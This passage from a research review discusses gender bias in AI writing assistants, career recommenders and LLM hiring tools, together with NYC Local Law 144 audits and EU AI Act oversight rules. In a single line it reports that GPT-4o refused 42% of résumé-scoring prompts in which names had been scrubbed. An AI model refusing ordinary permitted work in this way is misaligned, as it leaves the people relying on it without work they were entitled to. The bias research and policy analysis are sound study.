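*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation of how this can happen to people who think about each suggestion. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already chosen which ideas they saw. Similarly, a student may reasonably agree that a graduate who counselled new students would make a good counsellor, and never consider the circuit prototype. Reading each suggestion critically would not help much, because the problem is what the assistant leaves out. Asking it for the best argument for each of three very different careers might help more.

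### An assistant with no measurable bias

*Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models* (Wambsganss, Su and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment on students' writing that found no transfer of bias. In it, 231 students wrote business plan reviews in German. In a university course, 52 students got general tips from a simpler program, such as advice to shorten their sentences. The others took part online, where 40 had no help and the rest received suggested sentences from GPT-2 (50 students), GPT-3 (44) or GPT-3.5 (45).

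The researchers measured bias by which words appear near words for men and words for women. For each word *w*, they calculated

bias(w) = log(P(w | male) / P(w | female))

where the two probabilities describe how often the word occurs close to male and to female terms. A positive score means that it occurs more often near male ones. If "profit" makes up 2% of the words near male terms and 1% of those near female terms, its score is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. They then averaged the scores in each review.

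| Help | Reviews | Average bias score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips in class | 310 | −0.024 | 0.275 |
| None | 40 | 0.065 | 0.487 |
| GPT-2 | 50 | −0.099 | 0.486 |
| GPT-3 | 44 | 0.115 | 0.570 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45 | −0.058 | 0.592 |

None of the differences between the four online groups is significant. Wambsganss and colleagues see this as a reason to be optimistic about AI writing support in classrooms.

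But the suggestions had no measurable bias to pass on, with scores of 0.000092 for GPT-2, 0.000062 for GPT-3.5 and exactly zero for GPT-3. The business plan was about ski instruction, so the sentences probably contained few words for men or women. The researchers acknowledge that the task was neutral and unsuited to measuring gender bias.

They did find bias inside one of the models, GPT-2. In its word embeddings, words about careers were much closer to men's names than to women's, with an effect size of 1.57 on a scale from −2 to 2. A related test on whole sentences found almost no bias (0.021). An association inside a model doesn't harm a reader until a task brings it out. Reviewing a ski business did not bring it out, but suggesting a career for a named person is much more likely to do so.

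The two studies' findings therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Students with a strongly biased source showed added bias, while those without a biased source showed none in German or English. Neither study tested a mildly biased assistant on a task where gender matters.

### Suggestions that go against the stereotype

If biased suggestions make writing more stereotyped, suggestions that contradict the stereotype might make it less so. Baumler and Daumé (2024) tested both kinds in *When Stereotypes GTG*. Their 414 participants wrote 2,865 short stories on a smartphone, continuing openings such as one about a visit to the doctor. Of the participants, 74 wrote without suggestions, and the other 340 saw up to three suggestions for the next word, as on an ordinary phone keyboard. For each of these 340 people's stories, the researchers set the model either to follow stereotypes,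 for example by making the doctor a man, or to contradict them.

The table converts the researchers' ratios of men to women into the share of women among characters whose gender the stories made clear.

| Character | No suggestions | Stereotyped suggestions | Counter-stereotypical suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | 13% | 9% | 42% |
| President | 6% | 3% | 30% |
| Doctor | 14% | 12% | 45% |

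Men remained more common in all three roles even when every suggestion favoured a woman. People tended to override the model in line with the stereotype, rejecting words that would have made the detective or the president a woman more often than words that would have made the character a man.

Stereotyped suggestions did not significantly change the results for any role compared with no suggestions. The share of women among presidents was about half as large with stereotyped suggestions, but this is weak evidence of an effect because there were so few women. Given the number of stories, the shares correspond to 3 women and 44 men without suggestions, and 3 women and 103 men with stereotyped ones.

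This seems to conflict with the large effect of the biased assistant on career plans. One likely reason is that the stories were already so stereotyped that the model could hardly make them more so, while students without AI suggested congruent jobs in only 45% of their plans. The assistants also differed in how much they wrote. A single suggested word such as "he" is easy to replace, but a chatbot can supply a career, the reasons for it and most of the wording.

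By drawing a straight line between their two extremes, Baumler and Daumé estimated that if a model suggested women and men equally often, only about 25.5% of the detectives in the stories would be women. That is close to women's actual share of US detectives, 26.3%, so whether it is a failure depends on whether the aim is equality or realism. If the model suggested women 26.3% of the time, only 17.7% of the detectives in the stories would be women, by the same estimate.

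Longer suggestions may work better. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026), 672 people evaluated two closely matched applicants, Jennifer and John, for a financial analyst job. According to an account by the University of Chicago, participants offered Jennifer a significantly lower salary than John when an AI assistant suggested neutral phrases or phrases about her warmth. The gap largely disappeared when it suggested phrases about her analytical ability, but participants were then less willing to work with her. The assistant gave John only neutral phrases, so it reduced the gap by suggesting praise for only one candidate, which an employer would find hard to do openly.

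People may also resist counter-stereotypical advice about their own careers. In *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), an older kind of recommender suggested three fields of study to each of 202 US students, based on their interests. One version learned separately from women's and men's choices, and the other had gender removed by a projection similar to those used on biographies. Students scored each suggestion 1 if they would consider it, 0.5 if they were unsure and 0 if they would not. The average score was 0.372 for the version that used gender and 0.279 for the other.

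The researchers attribute this to students' own biases, and found that students were least willing to consider fields they thought the other gender dominated. But the researchers had also removed the tendency to favour popular fields from the version without gender, so it may have suggested more obscure ones, which students of any gender would be less likely to accept. And 82% of the students had already settled on a field, so the experiment provides little evidence about undecided students, whom such advice might influence most.

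## Evidence from current language models and from hiring practice

Schoeffer and colleagues, and Hossain and colleagues, designed their experiments so that the AI gave stereotyped advice. Audits measure how often models do this on their own. In an audit, researchers give a model profiles that differ only in gender and compare the answers.

### Job suggestions

The audit closest to a student asking a chatbot about jobs is a small study, *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026). The researchers invented 24 Italian graduates under 35, half of them women. Each profile stated the person's gender, age, broad field of experience and seniority (junior or senior). The researchers asked GPT-5, through the ordinary ChatGPT website, to suggest a job, an industry and three adjectives for each graduate. They ran every prompt three times in August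 and September 2025, which gave 72 answers.

The suggested jobs (*p* = 0.27) and industries (*p* = 0.38) did not differ significantly between women and men, but the adjectives did (*p* = 0.002).

| Kind of adjective | Examples | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational and emotional | empathetic, supportive | 27 | 11 |
| Leadership and influence | ambitious, persuasive | 13 | 25 |
| Practical and reliable | determined, responsible | 21 | 37 |

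With 36 suggestions for each gender, the margin of error on the difference between genders is about 23 percentage points for a kind of job that makes up half the suggestions. GPT-5 could therefore stereotype quite heavily without the study detecting it. Three answers about the same profile also tend to be similar, so the *p*-value makes the evidence on adjectives look stronger than it is.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, used a far larger sample of 2,484 anonymised résumés. They made twelve versions of each, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Work history, education and skills stayed the same, while names, titles, pronouns and some descriptive phrases changed with gender. Five models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, each suggested ten jobs for each version.

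The models put a managerial job first slightly more often for men, by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points. Even this difference may not be due to gender itself, because some of the men's versions contained phrases such as "senior manager". A model probably has to infer less from a full résumé than from a profile with one line on experience. But the researchers sorted the first job title into only five categories, such as managerial, analytical and administrative. If "professor" and "teacher" fell into the same category, this measure would miss a shift from one to the other.

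In *Hire Me or Not?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked models to choose between a man and a woman, using a dataset of 73,500 prompts on 62 occupations. Each prompt describes two people, such as Andrew and Shirley, only as neighbours. The model answers questions about whether each person has certain skills, whether each is qualified for an occupation, and finally who is more qualified. "Unknown" is the sensible answer to the last question, since the prompt gives no information about either person's work.

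For each occupation, the researchers measured how often a model called both people unqualified but still picked one, then subtracted the rate for men from the rate for women. GPT-3.5 strongly favoured women as politicians (+0.84) and men as pilots (−0.66) and mechanics (−0.62). In the newer GPT-4o-mini, the largest differences all favoured women, including those for surgeons (+0.32) and pilots (+0.20). Both models are now old, but the change between them is an early example of a pattern in later audits.

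### Résumé scores that favour women

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 13 models released between 2023 and 2026. Each model read applications for about 6,000 entry-level jobs in the United States and gave a yes-or-no answer on whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview. The study compared 48,048 pairs of applications that were identical except that one had a man's name and the other a woman's.

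GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, answered yes for men 1.92 percentage points more often than for women. Ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two showed no difference. Only one gap exceeded 2.12 points, so most of the models treated women and men almost alike. The evidence for a reversal since 2023 also depends on a single older model.

A preference for women also appears outside the United States. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, converted 60 résumés from finance and healthcare into the standard Japanese format and gave each one twelve women's and twelve men's names in turn. Five models scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for a high-status and a low-status job in each sector. Women scored 0.16 points higher on average, and they scored higher for all four jobs: finance manager, doctor,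 secretary and nurse. Llama 3.3 was the only model that showed no significant preference.

Telling the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender made no meaningful difference overall. Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the gap, which was inevitable because the two versions of a résumé differed only in the name. Real applications contain other signs of gender, as the tests on scrubbed biographies showed. GPT-4o also unexpectedly refused to answer 42% of the prompts in which a privacy filter had replaced the names.

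*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on 120 résumés. The researchers asked each model separately whether to hire the candidate, how qualified the candidate was and what to pay. Women were about 14% more likely to get a job offer, and most models rated them as more qualified. But all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini recommended lower pay for women on average. The paper is based on a 2024 thesis, so its models are out of date, but newer ones show the same contrast between hiring and pay.

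### How the task and wording change the result

The next table shows whom each model favoured, comparing the results of Hoffstedde et al. and Gao et al. with the salary targets that Born et al. obtained for otherwise identical job candidates.

| Model | Scoring Japanese résumés | Choosing US candidates to interview | Suggesting a salary target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Women | Not tested | Men, by $15,915 |
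| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Women | Neither | Men |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Neither | Women | Men, by $1,594 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Not tested | Neither | Men |

None of these models is simply biased for or against women. One possible explanation is that developers train models to avoid rejecting women but focus less on salaries. Nobody has tested this directly, and the studies also differ in language, occupations and names.

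Born and colleagues also found gender differences in the rest of the advice. When the models ranked 25 terms that a candidate could negotiate, the odds that they gave remote work and parental leave a higher priority were more than twice as high for women as for men. They ranked company shares and help with relocation higher for men. The prompts did not mention children or personal preferences.

The wording of a résumé can matter as much as the name. Keita and colleagues found that all five models estimated higher salaries for the men's versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%. To separate the causes, they used 300 of the résumés and tested four of the models in two roles each, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training. Descriptions typical of men, such as "decisive" rather than "empathetic", raised the estimate in all eight cases. When the descriptions were the same, a man's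 name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. An audit that changes only names would miss the part of the gap that comes from how people describe women and men.

Instructions in the prompt can even reverse which gender a model favours. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, gave six small open models 332,044 Indian job advertisements and asked whether to interview "Mr X" or the equally qualified "Ms X". Llama-3.1 chose the woman 41% of the time. This fell to 11% when it was told to act as a disagreeable person, and rose above 95% when it was told to act as someone very open to new experience. An employer who adds a few lines about the recruiter's character to a prompt could therefore change which candidate the model chooses.

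The form of the answer also matters. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four open models on résumés with and without certain qualifications. Removing three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé lowered one model's average score from 72 to 59.5 out of 100, but the model shortlisted both versions every time. A small gender gap in scores might likewise never appear in yes-or-no decisions. When the models compared two résumés, they picked the stronger one more often if it came second, so an audit that always put the man first would confuse gender with order. (The study's own test of names compares Indian caste groups rather than women and men, and found no significant difference.)

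### How a preference for women can hide stereotyped matching

Suppose a model chooses between an equally qualified man and woman for each of 100 professor posts and 100 teacher posts. It picks the woman for 60 of the professor posts and 90 of the teacher posts. Women get 75% of the recommendations, so an auditor who looked only at the total would report a bias against men. But 80% of the men's recommendations are for professor posts, compared with 40% of the women's.

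Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found this combination in real job advertisements. The six models they tested chose the woman between 1.4% (Ministral) and 87.3% (Gemma) of the time. To compare the models fairly, they adjusted each one's threshold until it chose women for half of the advertisements. They then calculated the dissimilarity index, which is the share of women who would have to change occupation for women and men to be spread across occupations in the same way.

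The index ranged from 21% to 38% and was highest for Gemma, the model that had favoured women most. After the adjustment, most models also matched women with lower-paid jobs. Advertised pay was about 9% lower in the jobs for which Llama-3.1 chose women than in those for which it chose men, and for Ministral the difference was about 57%. An older model, Llama-3, matched women with better-paid jobs.

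The same pattern appears when models write stories. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, had ten models write 75 stories about each of 106 occupations. In 35 occupations, at least 80% of the main characters were women, while men reached that share in only five. The researchers also ranked the occupations from most female to most male. For all ten models, this ranking was closer to people's stereotypes than to US employment figures, although the stereotype ratings came from a 2003 study.

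Chen and colleagues suspect that the high share of women comes from post-training, which turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant. They base this on a comparison with GPT-2 XL, an older model without post-training, whose main characters were men in 82% of stories. But GPT-2 XL also differs from the newer models in size and training data.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* provides better evidence because it compares successive versions of one model, OLMo 3. By the final stage of post-training, the odds that the model portrayed a worker as a woman were 3.14 times as high as before post-training, but the differences between occupations persisted.

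A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. If women are 20% of the engineers and 80% of the nurses in a model's stories, multiplying the odds that a character is a woman by 3.14 raises these shares to 44% and 93%. Women's share increases in both jobs, but the model still associates nursing with women much more than it does engineering.

The cause is not entirely clear. Even before post-training, OLMo 3 overrepresented women relative to US employment figures in nearly all of the 84 occupations the researchers considered. The examples used in the first stage of post-training contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, a difference the researchers consider too small to explain the change.

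### From audits to hiring practice

In the best-known case from hiring practice, Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental tool for rating job applicants. The tool had learned from past résumés, most of them from men, and marked down résumés containing the word "women's". According to Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, internal audits revealed the bias. The case shows that a real company's data can produce the kind of proxy that researchers found in biographies, but it does not show how common the problem is.

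Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells software for screening applicants, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not decide whether the claims are true, but the case may eventually provide more information.

How recruiters use these tools is also uncertain. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters who used generative AI. The recruiters generally believed they had the final say, but AI often helped define job qualifications, write interview criteria and summarise what candidates had said. It could therefore influence a decision before the recruiter was aware of making one.

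People can override only the recommendations they see. If a search tool leaves someone like Anna Keller off its list of professors, a recruiter would have to search independently to find her, as some recruiters did at the Danish job portal.

Many recruiters told Surati and colleagues that they felt compelled to use AI because managers demanded it, applicants were using it or they needed to work faster, but they reported only small gains in efficiency. The researchers also found signs that recruiters, especially junior ones, were losing skills they would need to check the AI's work. The interviews are better evidence of how these problems arise than of how common they are. Only 22 people took part, of whom 19 were among the 560 the researchers contacted on LinkedIn and three came through personal contacts and referrals.

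Gerszberg and colleagues cite an estimate from the Society for Human Resource Management that about one in four organisations use automation or AI in hiring. Neither this estimate nor the audits and interviews show how often a person checks the software's decisions. It would be useful to count checks of top-ranked candidates separately from checks of rejected ones, because only checks of rejected candidates can reveal wrongful rejections.

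None of these studies measures stereotype-consistent occupation errors in a working recruitment system or follows their effect on who gets hired. Kaya and Bogers's study in Denmark came closer because it had records of whom recruiters contacted, but it did not measure which recommendations were wrong. We therefore cannot estimate from this evidence how many women professors miss interviews because software labels them teachers.

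### What New York City's audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Gao and colleagues described it as in effect in June 2026. An independent auditor must examine a tool within the year before an employer uses it, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law does not require a person to review each decision.

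The main measure is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, this is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The law sets no minimum ratio.

The impact ratio is a form of demographic parity. If an employer used the invented classifier to select professors from the 400 people in its table, the ratio would be 0.79, and the audit would show that women were at a disadvantage.

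Now suppose that 90% of the women who apply are professors, but only 70% of the men are, and the error rates stay the same. The classifier selects about 73% of the women and 70% of the men, for an impact ratio of 0.97. Men appear slightly worse off, although the classifier still misses 20% of female professors and only 8% of male professors. An auditor would have to know each applicant's true occupation to find these errors.

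An audit that combines different jobs could also miss stereotyped matching, because a preference for women as teachers and for men as professors can cancel out in the total. Reporting the ratio for each job would help reveal these preferences.

The law covers only candidates who have applied for a job, so it would not help Keller if a recruiter never found her biography online. It also applies only to tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement. Under the city's rules, the tool's output must count for more than any other criterion or be able to overrule a person's conclusion. Employers whose recruiters believe they have the final say might decide that their tools are exempt.

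### What the EU requires of human oversight

The EU AI Act treats recruitment systems as high-risk, including those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. It could therefore cover some of the systems that affect Keller before she applies.

Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may tend to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

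These duties do not yet apply to recruitment systems. The law is partly in force and due to take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. An amendment passed in 2026 moved the main deadline for recruitment and other stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). It delayed the deadline by 16 months and left the requirements for human oversight unchanged. Raposo, who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment mainly bought time.

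A competent reviewer who reads Keller's biography could correct her label, but patterns across many people are hard to spot one case at a time. The Act's separate rules on data are better suited to finding these patterns because they require developers to examine their data for possible biases.

| Problem | Human oversight under the EU AI Act | Audit under Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| One woman professor is labelled a teacher | Detectable if a competent person reads her biography | Not detectable |
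| The system misses women professors more often than men | Not detectable from single cases | Detectable only if women's selection rate also falls |
| The system favours women overall | Not detectable from single cases | Detectable |
| The system steers women to teaching and men to professorships | Not detectable from single cases | Detectable only if the audit separates the jobs |
| The system suggests lower salaries for women | Not detectable from single cases | Not measured |
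| Reviewers accept wrong recommendations | Detectable only if someone checks the reviewers' decisions | Not measured |

People who can override a recommendation do not always know when they should, as the experiments with biographies showed. An employer could test its reviewers by including some cases with known answers and comparing how often they correct wrong labels with how often they change right ones, separately for women and men.
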